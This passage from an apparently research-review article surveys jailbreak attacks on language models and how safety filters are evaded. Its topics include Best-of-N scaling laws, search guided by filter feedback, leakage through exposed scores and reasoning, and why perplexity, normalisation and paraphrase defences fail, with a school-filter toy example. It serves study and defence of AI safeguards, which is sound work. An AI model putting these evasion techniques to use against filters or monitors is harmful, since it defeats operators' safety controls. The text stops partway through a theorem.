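This is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ when averaged over random draws of the queries. But p, the mean of q, may depend heavily on a few high values that a small sample doesn't contain.

Jones and colleagues estimate those high values from the ten highest in the test sample. They convert each q to a score, −log(−log q). According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, a plot of the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score should often be nearly straight for the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to estimate the highest q among a much larger number of queries.

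The main experiment used 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used small samples of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in large ones. With 900 queries in the test and 90,000 in the simulated deployment, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one distribution to all the queries instead of only the top ten.

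A factor of ten is a large margin, because for small values of q it is the difference between an attacker needing 1,000 attempts and needing 10,000. Even so, a developer learns much more from such a forecast than from the fact that all 900 test queries failed.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute from the model's word probabilities without generating any replies. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the best query would work more than half the time. They also applied the method to ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of developer instructions for an assistant, and predicted the highest probability that the model would choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question.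 Their average error was 5 percentage points.

All of this assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who change their queries in response to the model's answers. Such an attacker would not draw from a fixed distribution and might soon reach values of q that random queries almost never reach.

### Power law or exponential

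Two challenges to the power law both imply that resistance eventually runs out faster than the law predicts, but for different reasons.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied attacks that add specially crafted text to a request and then sample many replies. Without the added text, they found a power law. With strong attacks on weaker models, the share of resisting requests fell faster, in a way that fitted

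1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

The first part is the familiar power law, with ν in place of b. The second part is exponential, and it outweighs the first once N is well above 1/μ. In Halder and colleagues' derivation of this form, μ is zero and only the power law remains if some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero. If an attack is strong enough to raise even the hardest requests above some minimum p, μ is positive.

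Suppose an attack in the worked example squeezes all the values of p upward slightly, so that the lowest possible value is 0.1% instead of zero. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts is then the old share multiplied by 0.999ᴺ. After 100 attempts, ASR@N is 76% instead of 74%, a difference too small to notice in a typical test. After 1,000 attempts it is 96% instead of 89%, and after 10,000 it is practically 100%. This nonzero minimum is much worse for a defender than a power law, because no request remains safe from an attacker who can make many attempts.

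The effect depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, departed clearly from a power law, while the curve for GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, stayed close to one. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* covers models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, two methods of producing the added text, and both AdvBench and HarmBench. Halder and colleagues also show that the two regimes arise in a theoretical model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. This makes their explanation coherent but doesn't establish that real attacks raise the minimum p.

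Biroli disputes both the power law and the exponential term. In his model, an attempt has to get over a barrier, and the success probability of variant v is

q(v) = e^(−A − h(v)/T)

with a maximum of 1. A is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request, h(v) is a random barrier that depends on the variant, and T is the temperature at which the target model samples its reply. Averaging over variants gives each request its own p, and Biroli calls −log p its effective barrier. He finds that effective barriers are approximately normally distributed across requests, which makes p approximately log-normal.

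A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely small values than a Beta distribution. In the worked example, the shares of requests with a p below 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% were 30%, 12% and 5%, so each step reduced the share by a factor of about 2.5. With the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, the corresponding shares are roughly 45%, 8% and 0.3%. The first step reduces the share by a factor of 6 and the second by a factor of about 25, so no single exponent b can describe the curve. The best-fitting exponent grows roughly in proportion to log N.

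Biroli's measurements show the same drift. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, it rose just as steadily, from 0.13 to 0.65. When Biroli fitted his model to data from up to 100 variants per request and extrapolated to 10,000, his estimates of the share of requests still failing were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. Estimates from a Beta distribution fitted to the same data were off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9.

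The results of Feng and colleagues provide weak support for the same thing. SABER's prediction for 1,000 attempts was too low in 9 of their 12 combinations, and they list this bias among the problems still to solve. A fixed exponent would produce such errors if the true exponent were rising. But the errors are small, and three of the Beta fits were poor for other reasons.

Biroli's model may also explain the reversal between the two attacks that Feng and colleagues compared. For a given average barrier, a wider spread means more easy requests, which succeed within a few attempts, and more very difficult ones, which take many. A defence with a wide spread therefore looks worse in a test with few attempts per request and better in one with many.

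He attributes the exponential term to the limited number of test requests. Any real test set contains a most difficult request, with some smallest p. Once N is well above 1 divided by that p, nearly everything else has succeeded, and the average curve simply follows the last survivor:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − p_min)ᴺ / P

where P is the number of requests. This is exponential, even if a larger test set would have included requests with a much smaller p. To check, Biroli drew random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset followed his predicted curve for a while and then broke away from it, and the larger the subset, the later this happened.

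Judge error can also create an exponential term. If a judge wrongly accepts 0.1% of failed attempts, every request has an apparent p of at least 0.1%, which produces the same curve as the example with a minimum p. This happened in Biroli's data. On the smaller Qwen model, the break came at about 100 attempts with his main judge, a small model called Granite Guardian. Among the answers to the 20 most difficult requests, he checked 97 that only this judge had marked as harmful, and found that two were. The break at 100 attempts was therefore mostly due to judge error. With the stricter judge, no break appeared within 10,000 attempts.

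None of this directly refutes Halder and colleagues. Biroli tested random noise and random spelling changes, and he excludes attacks that optimise the added text, the kind that produced the exponential term. The two studies also count different things, since Halder and colleagues sample many replies to a request with crafted text added, while Biroli draws a new variant for every attempt in his main comparison. Strong attacks could well create a true minimum p where random noise does not. But Halder and colleagues also used a finite set of requests and an automated judge, so their curves could contain the same artefacts.

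Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran measure an attacker's effort in computing operations instead of attempts, so they can compare random sampling with attacks that do much more computation per attempt. They fit a curve that rises exponentially towards a ceiling. Because they use a different measure of effort, their results don't settle the argument about how success grows with the number of attempts, N.

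### Data that would decide between them

The most direct test would be to repeat the strong attacks with many more requests. If the exponential term comes from the finite test set, it should appear at a larger N as the set grows. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.4, with ten times as many requests, the smallest p should be about 300 times smaller, and the exponential term should appear at an N about 300 times larger. If the attack imposes a minimum p, the term should still appear at roughly N = 1/μ, no matter how many requests the researchers add. With a log-normal distribution and a narrow spread of barriers, that point moves much less as the test set grows, so a few hundred requests might not be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

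The researchers would also need reliable labels for the hardest requests, since a handful of these determine the end of the curve. People could read the apparent successes for the few dozen requests that took the most attempts, as Biroli did for his 20. Running the same judge on answers known to be harmless would show how large a minimum p the judge's errors alone create.

Telling a fixed exponent from a drifting one is easier, but it requires a wide range of N over which no single request accounts for most of the remaining resistance. Biroli's data for the larger Qwen model meet this condition up to 5,000 attempts, and the exponent clearly drifts over that range. A similar experiment on a leading commercial model, using a few thousand requests and ordinary spelling changes instead of internal noise, would show whether the drift is general.

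## Search guided by feedback from the filter

An attacker who uses each failure to write a better variant can make later attempts more likely to succeed. How quickly the success rate rises depends largely on how much the attacker can learn from a failed attempt.

### The loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose: write one or more new variants.
2. Score: send them and record the feedback.
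3. Select: keep the most promising ones.
4. Update: use them to decide how to write the next variants.

Random variation leaves out the last two steps.

Suppose Maya's school brings back its word filter, this time with a much longer list. Her question now has ten words, and she has thought of five wordings for each that keep its meaning. For each word, the filter gives the five wordings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, in an order she doesn't know. It adds up the points and blocks any message with 5 or more. Maya can write her question in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ways, of which 1,001 pass, or about one in 9,756. With random variation, she would need roughly 6,760 messages for an even chance of getting one past the filter.

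Now suppose the school's error page shows the total score. Maya's original message uses the 4-point wording of every word, so it scores 40. She tries each of the four alternatives for the first word and notes how the total changes, then does the same for the other nine words. After 41 messages, including the original, she knows the lowest-scoring wording of every word, and a message that combines them scores 0. The method works because the points for one word don't depend on the other words, so she can search for the best wording of each word separately instead of searching through all the combinations.

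### Ways of proposing the next variant

Maya could also choose her changes at random instead of systematically. In local random search, or hill climbing, she changes one randomly chosen word to a random alternative, keeps the change if the total falls, and otherwise undoes it. This is Rastrigin's method applied to words. Starting from 40 points, she needs about 117 proposals on average to reach 0, because some proposals repeat earlier ones or raise the total. She only needs to know that a lower total is better, not that the filter adds up points.

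An evolutionary search keeps a population of messages. In each round, Maya discards the messages with the highest scores, copies the others with small random changes (mutation), and joins parts of different messages (crossover). Suppose two of her messages score 12 each. In one, the first five words score 1 and the last five score 11. In the other, the halves score 9 and 3. Joining the 1-point half to the 3-point half gives a message that scores 4, which passes. Crossover is most useful when the parts of a message contribute to the score separately, as they do here.

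A language model can also propose the changes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested a well-known method of this kind called PAIR. An attacking model receives the current prompt, the target model's answer and a judge's yes-or-no verdict, and writes a new prompt. The verdict contains little information, but the answer may contain much more. If the school's assistant replies that it can't discuss events planned for Maya, she learns that it understood the question and that her name is part of the problem. She might then ask which rooms are free on Friday afternoon, a question that a program that only counts points would be unlikely to find.

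Attackers can combine these methods. In Nasr and colleagues' search attack, a language model writes the mutations for an evolutionary search. In their reinforcement-learning attack, the scores also update the attacking model's parameters, so it proposes better variants as the search goes on. They treat human testing as another instance of the same loop. They recruited more than 500 testers for an online competition because experienced people still often find attacks that automated methods miss.

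With any of these methods, an attacker who minimises only the filter's score can easily end up with a message that passes but gets no useful answer. Many attacks therefore score variants by the target model's response and require every variant to pass the filter.

### Local optima and plateaus

With an additive filter, every improvement leads towards the lowest score. This isn't generally true of learned filters, in which the effect of one word can depend on another. Suppose the school trains a filter on messages from pupils whom staff caught disguising a single word. It might give these harm scores, with a threshold of 0.5:

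| | "party" | "bash" |
|---|---|---|
| "surprise" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "secret" | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Maya starts from "surprise party" and finds that either change alone raises the score. If she accepts only changes that lower it, she stays where she is, although "secret bash" would pass. Her starting point is a local optimum, meaning it's better than all its neighbours but not the best overall.

When no single-word change lowers the score, the attacker can start again from a different message, occasionally accept a change that raises the score, or work with a varied population of messages. She can also change more than one word at a time, but the number of possible changes grows quickly. A ten-word message with four alternatives per word has 40 single changes, 720 double changes and 7,680 triple changes. For the same reason, the guarantee that Solis and Wets proved for random search is of limited practical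 help, because getting close to the best value may take more time than the attacker has.

A plateau is a region where small changes don't affect the score, so the search can't tell where to go next. If the school's error page shows only that the filter blocked the message, nearly all of Maya's variants lie on a plateau. A single change can lower a message's total by at most 4 points, so if a message has 9 points or more, all 40 single changes lead to another block. This is true of 99.6% of her variants. Local random search does no better there than wandering at random.

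Maya can get around this by sending messages that don't ask her question. She writes ten harmless words that have no points, then replaces one with a word from her original question. The message now has 4 points and passes. When she swaps in a second original word, it has 8 points and the filter blocks it. She goes back to the version with one original word and uses it to test alternatives for the other nine original words. Even 1 more point brings the total to 5, so only the alternative with no points passes. To test alternatives for the word she has been using, she starts with a different original word.

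This takes 42 messages, one more than when the total was visible, and then she can combine the wordings that pass. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters also looked for messages at the boundary between passing and failing, where a small change can alter the result. The method works so well here because a word adds the same number of points in every message. Results from one message apply less reliably to another when the filter judges the text as a whole.

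### How much one reply can teach

These differences can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. An answer that is almost certain in advance contains much less. When Maya sends a random variant, the reply is nearly always a block, so it contains about 0.0015 bits on average. In her test message, one alternative in four passes, so each reply contains about 0.8 bits on average, more than 500 times as much.

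Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turned this idea into an estimate of how many queries an attack needs:

N_min = log₂(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the probability of error the attacker will accept. I is the mutual information between what the attacker observes and the property they want to know, such as whether an attack succeeds. It measures how much one observation reduces their uncertainty on average. For an error rate of 1%, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, so an attacker who gains 0.01 bits per query needs about 660 queries, and one who gains 0.1 bits needs about 66. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of queries.

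The derivation assumes that the unknown property stays the same throughout the attack, and that each reply depends only on the query, this property and fresh randomness. It doesn't cover an operator who changes the filter halfway through or treats a suspicious account differently. The attacker may choose each query based on earlier replies, and I is then the most information any single query could provide. To show that an attacker can come close to the bound, Kaneko and Baldwin also assume a yes-or-no property with both answers equally likely, and replies that are independent once the property is fixed.

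The formula can't be a strict lower limit, although Kaneko and Baldwin present it as one. Suppose Maya thinks there's an even chance that the party is on Friday, and the assistant truthfully tells her whether it is. She gains 1 bit and is certain after one query, whereas the formula gives almost 7 queries for an error rate of 1%. The problem is in the last step of the proof, which relies on Fano's inequality. The inequality requires the attacker to gain roughly as much information as they lacked at the start, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no property, rather than log₂(1/ε) bits.

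The formula is still a useful rule of thumb for weak signals. If each reply shifts the odds only slightly, the attacker has to accumulate evidence, and the number of queries is proportional to log(1/ε)/I. But the constant can be smaller. In the simplest case, with two equally likely possibilities and a weak, symmetrical signal, an attacker who stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs on average about a quarter as many queries as the formula gives.

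An attacker can also get past a filter without learning exactly how it works. Maya needs 20 bits of information to know which wording of each word has no points, because there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possibilities. She would have to send more than 13,000 random variants to get that much information, but after about 6,760 she has an even chance of having got one through. Conversely, an attacker might learn everything about a filter and discover that no variant passes.

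### The effect of exposing scores and reasoning

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks were meant to obtain harmful answers, extract a developer's hidden instructions, or recover text that the researchers had made a model unlearn. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. Attacks took about 1,000 queries to succeed when the attacker saw only the final answer, about 100 when the attacker also saw the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full reasoning text.

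For the two attacks that used feedback, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the information gained per query. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this relationship is a line with a slope of −1, and the measured slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 on the seven models. A third attack paraphrased the request until something worked. It needed far more queries, and its slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so the additional information made no consistent difference, as one would expect of an attack that doesn't use it.

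The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kaneko and Baldwin describe it as roughly a tenfold reduction in one place and a reduction of one to two orders of magnitude in another. Most of the models wrote their "reasoning" because they were asked to think step by step, and this may differ from the reasoning of a model trained to work through problems. In the tests of harmful answers, an attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the reply as harmful in any way, whether or not it answered the request. The researchers also had to estimate the information per query with another trained model, which is hard to do accurately.

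They also found that making replies less random made them less informative, which increased the number of queries. Less informative replies can't slow down Best-of-N in this way, because it doesn't use them when drawing the next variant.

### What an interface should reveal

An operator can make guided search much harder by giving less detailed feedback. A harm score is the most obvious thing to withhold. Attackers can also use error messages that name the offending word or the rule that was broken, token probabilities, the reasoning behind a refusal, and any sign of which layer stopped the request. Even response times can help them if blocked messages come back sooner than answers.

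Some of this information is useful to other people. The pupil whose history question about a party got blocked would like to know why, and a company that builds a product on a commercial filter needs the scores to choose a threshold. The filter's operator can give the company the scores without showing them to the product's users. It can also make the scores less precise. If the school rounded its totals to the nearest ten, about four out of five single-word changes would make no visible difference. Maya could still make progress by changing several words at once, but she would need more messages.

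Kaneko and Baldwin suggest that operators consider disclosure together with query limits, which makes sense because the attacker's total information depends on both. With fifty queries, Maya learns less than 0.1 bits about the school's filter if she sends random variants, but she could learn all 20 bits she needs if she chooses her test messages well.

Returning only a refusal, without a score, does not guarantee safety, and it does nothing to stop random variation. An attacker can also get feedback from a model they control, then send the results of that search to the real target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised text on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, it succeeded on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so further searching on the small model would probably not have helped much. Still, 15% is high for an attack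 developed without feedback from the target.

### Which search is cheapest

The number of queries is a poor measure of computation when one method sends a single message per step and another runs the target model over a hundred times. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) compared four kinds of attack by the computation they used: optimisation of the text, rewriting by a language model, selection among random samples, and evolutionary search. Methods based on prompting a language model were generally the most efficient. To find out why, they ran different methods from the same point in a search, and the prompted changes improved the attack more than the optimisation steps did. Prompting also produced less conspicuous text. All else being equal, misinformation was easier to obtain than other harmful content.

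Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that optimisation required a lot of computation. They measured the computation needed to succeed on half of the 200 HarmBench requests. The table gives the average per request, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5.

| Parameters of the target model | Gradient search | Rewriting by a language model | Random choice of known disguises |
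|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |

The method in the table that needs the fewest resources doesn't use feedback. It picks one of eight known disguises at random for each attempt, and it needs few resources partly because other people have already found the disguises. With up to ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest of the three models, compared with 97% for rewriting. The gap was wider on Qwen3-4B, a newer model, where the rates were 86% and 98%. An attacker who knows a few tricks may therefore do best to try those first and start a guided search only for the requests on which they fail.

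Gradient search took twenty times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, mostly because running a model 15 times the size takes around 15 times as much computation. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the largest model was twenty times as hard to fool. Each step of gradient search runs the target model on 128 candidate texts, while the other two methods run it only once per attempt and use part of their computation on a judge model whose size stays the same. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to gradient search, which had only ten steps here instead of the usual 500.

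Howe and colleagues likewise found that without safety training, larger models aren't necessarily more robust. The attacker's computing budget had a more predictable effect, with success rising smoothly as computation increased, even against models trained on examples of attacks.

Optimisation outperformed rewriting by a language model in a different comparison. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on ten open models, with safety instructions and a fixed rule against improbable text in place. Every attack was adapted to the rule. On average, local random search succeeded on 82% of requests, gradient search on 24%, an evolutionary method on 19%, and rewriting by a language model on 13%. Random search also needed the least computation. That attack came from Andriushchenko, Croce and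 Flammarion, who showed in 2024 that simple adaptive methods could get past the refusal training of leading models.

The attacks in this comparison received different feedback, which partly explains their different results. The random search used the target model's word probabilities, so it could detect a small improvement even when the model still refused, while the rewriting model received only text. The random search also began with a handwritten template around the request, which may explain much of its success. Gradient search had even more detailed feedback and still did much worse, so differences in feedback can't fully explain the results.

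These results make it hard to rank whole families of search. Random search and gradient search both optimise text, yet their success rates in Boreiko and colleagues' tests differed by 58 percentage points, a far larger gap than the one between gradient search and rewriting. Choosing a different method to represent a family could therefore have reversed the conclusion. When testing a defence, it makes sense to try several kinds of search, preferably each adapted to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did with twelve published defences.

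### When the target is more capable than the attacker

When a language model does the rewriting, success also depends on how capable that model is. In tests of more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, more capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The attacking models imitated human testers, who try to persuade or mislead the target. Their success correlated with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that persuasion takes some understanding of people.

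This partly helps developers of the most capable models, since attackers who rely on weaker open models should find those models difficult to manipulate. But it also makes a low success rate harder to interpret. If a developer tests a new model with last year's attacking model, the attack may fail because the attacking model is too weak, and a stronger one could appear a few months later. Some attackers may also have access to a model as capable as the target, although they would first have to get it to help with the attack.

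Even with a large gap, Franco's guided attack worked on 5% of requests to Claude Fable 5. Local random search depends even less on the attacker's abilities, because it proposes changes at random and uses the score to tell good changes from bad ones. A capable target model offers no particular protection against this search if the interface gives the attacker a detailed score.

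## Why fixed rules miss random variants

Local random search needs a score, but an attacker can get past many fixed rules without one, because the rules cover only a small share of the ways to write a message. Suppose the school's filter has a list of forbidden sentences that includes "The surprise party is on Friday". Each of the sentence's 26 letters can be a capital or a small letter, so there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, ways to capitalise it. A list of a million of these would cover only 1.5%. If Maya capitalised the sentence at random to see whether the assistant would confirm the date, she would get past the list 98.5% of the time.

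The school can fix this by converting every message to lower case before checking it against the list. All 67 million versions then become the same sentence, so the list needs only one entry.

### Changes that a rule can undo

In normalisation, the filter converts each text to a standard form and checks that form instead of the original. A rule undoes a change when the text has the same standard form before and after the change.

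Lower-casing does not correct letters that are out of order. If the first and last letters of each word stay fixed, the six inner letters of "surprise" can appear in 6!/2 = 360 orders, because r occurs twice, and the three inner letters of "party" in 6, which makes 2,160 forms of the phrase, including the correct one. A second rule can remove these differences by sorting the inner letters of every word alphabetically. With both rules, all 17.7 million combinations of capitals and letter orders become one entry. The filter must lower-case first, because computers normally sort capitals before small letters, and sorting first would give "party" and "paRty" different standard forms.

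Sorting also gives some different words the same standard form, such as "trial" and "trail". If the school's filter blocked "trial" to keep a mock trial secret, it would also block questions about the nature trail. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) counted such collisions in the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words of British English. Of its 1.09 million distinct words, only 1,372 (0.12%) became identical to at least one other word when their inner letters were sorted. But some of these words are very common, such as "from" and "form", and their average frequency implies that they make up about 2.5% of running text. Sorting all the letters, including the first and last, would undo more changes, but the words that collide would then make up roughly a third of the text.

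The rest of the sentence usually shows which word the writer meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous word in 2.6 million cases and had BERT, a small, older language model, choose between the candidates. It was correct 96.6% of the time, but did much worse on "spectre" and "sceptre", which fit into similar sentences. The other words in these tests had their normal spelling, so the task was easier than reading a fully scrambled message. A filter that runs a language model on every ambiguous word is also no longer a fixed rule, and it takes more computation than one.

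Replaced letters are harder to undo. Changing one letter of "surprise party" gives 325 forms (13 letters × 25 replacements). If the school also counted any word that differs from a listed word by one letter, "take", "case" and "lake" would each get the 2 points for "cake", and the filter would block "Can I take my case to the lake?" with a score of 6.

Normalisation does less harm if the filter normalises only its own copy of a message and the assistant still receives the original. Confusing two words can then cause a false positive, but the assistant still sees the question as the user wrote it. If the school passed on the normalised text instead, even lower-casing would lose information, such as the difference between "Polish" and "polish".

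When a rule completely undoes one kind of change, that change alone never succeeds, however many attempts the attacker makes. But Best-of-N combines several kinds of changes in each attempt, and the attacker needs only one combination that the rules don't undo and the target model can still understand.

A filter cannot undo rewording. To catch "Where is everyone meeting to celebrate with me?", the school could add "meeting" and "celebrate" to the list, but the filter would then block questions about staff meetings and national holidays. Maya could also rephrase the question again.

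### Blocking improbable text

Instead of listing forbidden messages, a filter can block text that doesn't look like normal writing. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

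Averaging perplexity over a whole message can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If a 100-token message has 90 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each and 10 consecutive gibberish tokens with a probability of 1 in a million each, its perplexity is only about 59. A filter that checks ten tokens at a time would find a window with a perplexity of a million.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions on five models with about 7 billion parameters each. The attack used a gradient search to add 20 tokens, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unaltered request in AdvBench, so only the added text could trigger the filter, which caught practically every attack.

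Perplexity filtering also blocked many harmless requests. On average, the whole-message filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that rejects everything it flags, and suggested using perplexity to decide which messages to check further.

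They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the search had to find text that both worked and had low perplexity. It minimised

(1 − α)·L_target + α·L_ppl

where L_target is low when the model is likely to comply, L_ppl is low when the text is predictable, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-message filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. By then, the added text was hardly more effective than sending the request without it. Jain and colleagues concluded that the available search methods were too weak to satisfy both conditions, and warned that this might change.

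Boreiko and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion a year later with a stronger search. Their filter is simpler, because it uses a table of how often one token follows another in a large collection of text:

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

The filter computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens and uses a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The success rate dropped to almost zero for attacks that produced gibberish and were not designed to pass the filter. But when local random search could use only changes that passed the filter, its average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%.

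A stricter threshold stopped more attacks. On one Llama 2 model, the adapted random search succeeded on about 62% of requests when the filter blocked 0.1% of ordinary text, but rarely on more than 25% when the filter blocked 5%. The choice of threshold depends on how many harmless messages the operator is willing to turn away. On the same model, Boreiko and colleagues also tested filters that used a language model to compute perplexity. The attack again succeeded on 62% of requests, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation.

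The harmless messages that get blocked may come mostly from particular groups of users. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests and counted how many their filter rejected because of the way they were written. It rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. The filter would disrupt a school with many German-speaking pupils far more than its 0.1% false-positive rate suggests.

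### Attack text that looks ordinary

A perplexity filter can work only if attacks are harder to predict than ordinary messages. This was true of the gradient-search attacks that Jain and colleagues tested, but it isn't true of attacks in general.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) compared three kinds of added text on 13 open models, with eight attempts per request. One consisted of random characters, one came from a gradient search, and one used tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that point. All three attacks also included a short fixed phrase, which accounts for part of their success. Li and Liu applied a perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000 to the whole request, and separately tested Llama Guard 3, a learned filter, on the models' answers.

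| Added text | No filter | Perplexity filter on the request | Learned filter on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| Gradient search | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Likely tokens | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The perplexity filter nearly eliminated the gradient attack but had almost no effect on the other two. Text from the gradient search had a median perplexity of about 30,000. The median for the likely tokens was 23, which is well within the range of ordinary writing. The random characters averaged 871, so they would often have passed even on their own, and the ordinary wording around them probably lowered their perplexity further. The learned filter greatly reduced the success of all three attacks, because a harmful answer looks much the same whatever the attacker added to the request.

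*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) found the same split when it tested four attacks. After it removed the 20% of prompts with the highest perplexity, 213 prompts from the gradient search remained, compared with at least 1,038 from each of the three methods that write fluent text.

Prompts written by people are also fluent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 attack prompts collected from public forums, code repositories and research papers. Most of the prompts wrap a harmful request in a story or a role for the model to play. A perplexity filter, tested for six open models at five thresholds, flagged none of the 3,000 records, though these are repeated checks of the same 100 prompts. The attacks had a lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also block most ordinary messages.

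The models could still refuse prompts that passed the filter. With no filter in place, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, and the other two complied with 24 and 56 of them.

### Rewriting the request

An operator can also alter every message before it reaches the target model, to try to break an attack without changing the meaning of ordinary requests. Jain and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

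In the first test, GPT-3.5 paraphrased each request. The gradient search had succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna, and paraphrasing reduced this to 5%, the same rate as for requests with no attack. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% with no attack. Alpaca, a model with hardly any refusal training, still complied with 88% of requests. Paraphrasing removes what the attacker added, but the target model still has to refuse the request that remains.

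Paraphrasing also lowered the models' scores on ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%, partly because the paraphrasing model sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. An attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can attack it too. Jain and colleagues found an input that made one such model return a ten-token attack string unchanged.

Paraphrasing would probably help against Maya's scrambled spelling. If the paraphrasing model can interpret her message, it will rewrite it in normal English, making the question easier for both the filter and the assistant to recognise. Paraphrasing would help much less against a message that is already fluent, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. Pratap and colleagues combined paraphrases and similar rewrites with a vote over several copies, and tested this defence on their human-written prompts. The average success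 rate was 16.0% with the defence and 13.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues' other method, retokenisation, changes how text is split into tokens without changing the text itself. A tokeniser starts with small pieces and merges pairs that often occur together, so a common word like "studying" may become a single token. Retokenisation skips some merges at random, so the model may get "study" and "ing" instead. An attack that depends on one exact sequence of tokens may then stop working, while the meaning of the text stays the same.

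When the tokeniser skipped 40% of merges, the success rate of the gradient search fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Answers to ordinary instructions got somewhat worse. Vicuna also complied with 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%, and Jain and colleagues suspected that refusal training works less well on text split into unusual tokens. This may also help explain why Best-of-N works, because odd capitals and misplaced letters split words into unusual tokens too. If so, retokenising every message would weaken refusals in the same way as the attacker's changes.

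### Text that the model understands and the filter does not

Random variation works against a system when the target model can interpret more kinds of text than the filter. *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which GPT-4 accurately reconstructed badly scrambled words. People can do this too, particularly when the first and last letters are in place. A word list can't reconstruct scrambled words, and a small learned filter may do it badly if its training data contained few such examples.

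The same goes for other languages and simple codes. If Maya asks her question in French, the assistant will understand it, but the school's list contains only English words. The school can add French words, and Maya can then try Spanish. As the assistant learns more languages, she gets more ways to ask, but the filter doesn't change until someone updates it.

Operators could close much of this gap by using a filter as capable as the target model, but this would add considerable cost and delay to every message. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that filters have to run quickly and with little computation, whereas the model may reason at length. The filter can therefore miss a harmful request that takes many steps to work out, even when the model understands it. Training a learned filter on varied text helps it handle the kinds of variation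 its developers thought to include, but doesn't give it more time or computation.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this gap can be impossible to close. Their theorem starts with a program G that writes harmless prompts and has many different ones to choose from. It states that there are a second program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ with these properties:

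- M′ gives harmful answers to prompts from G′.
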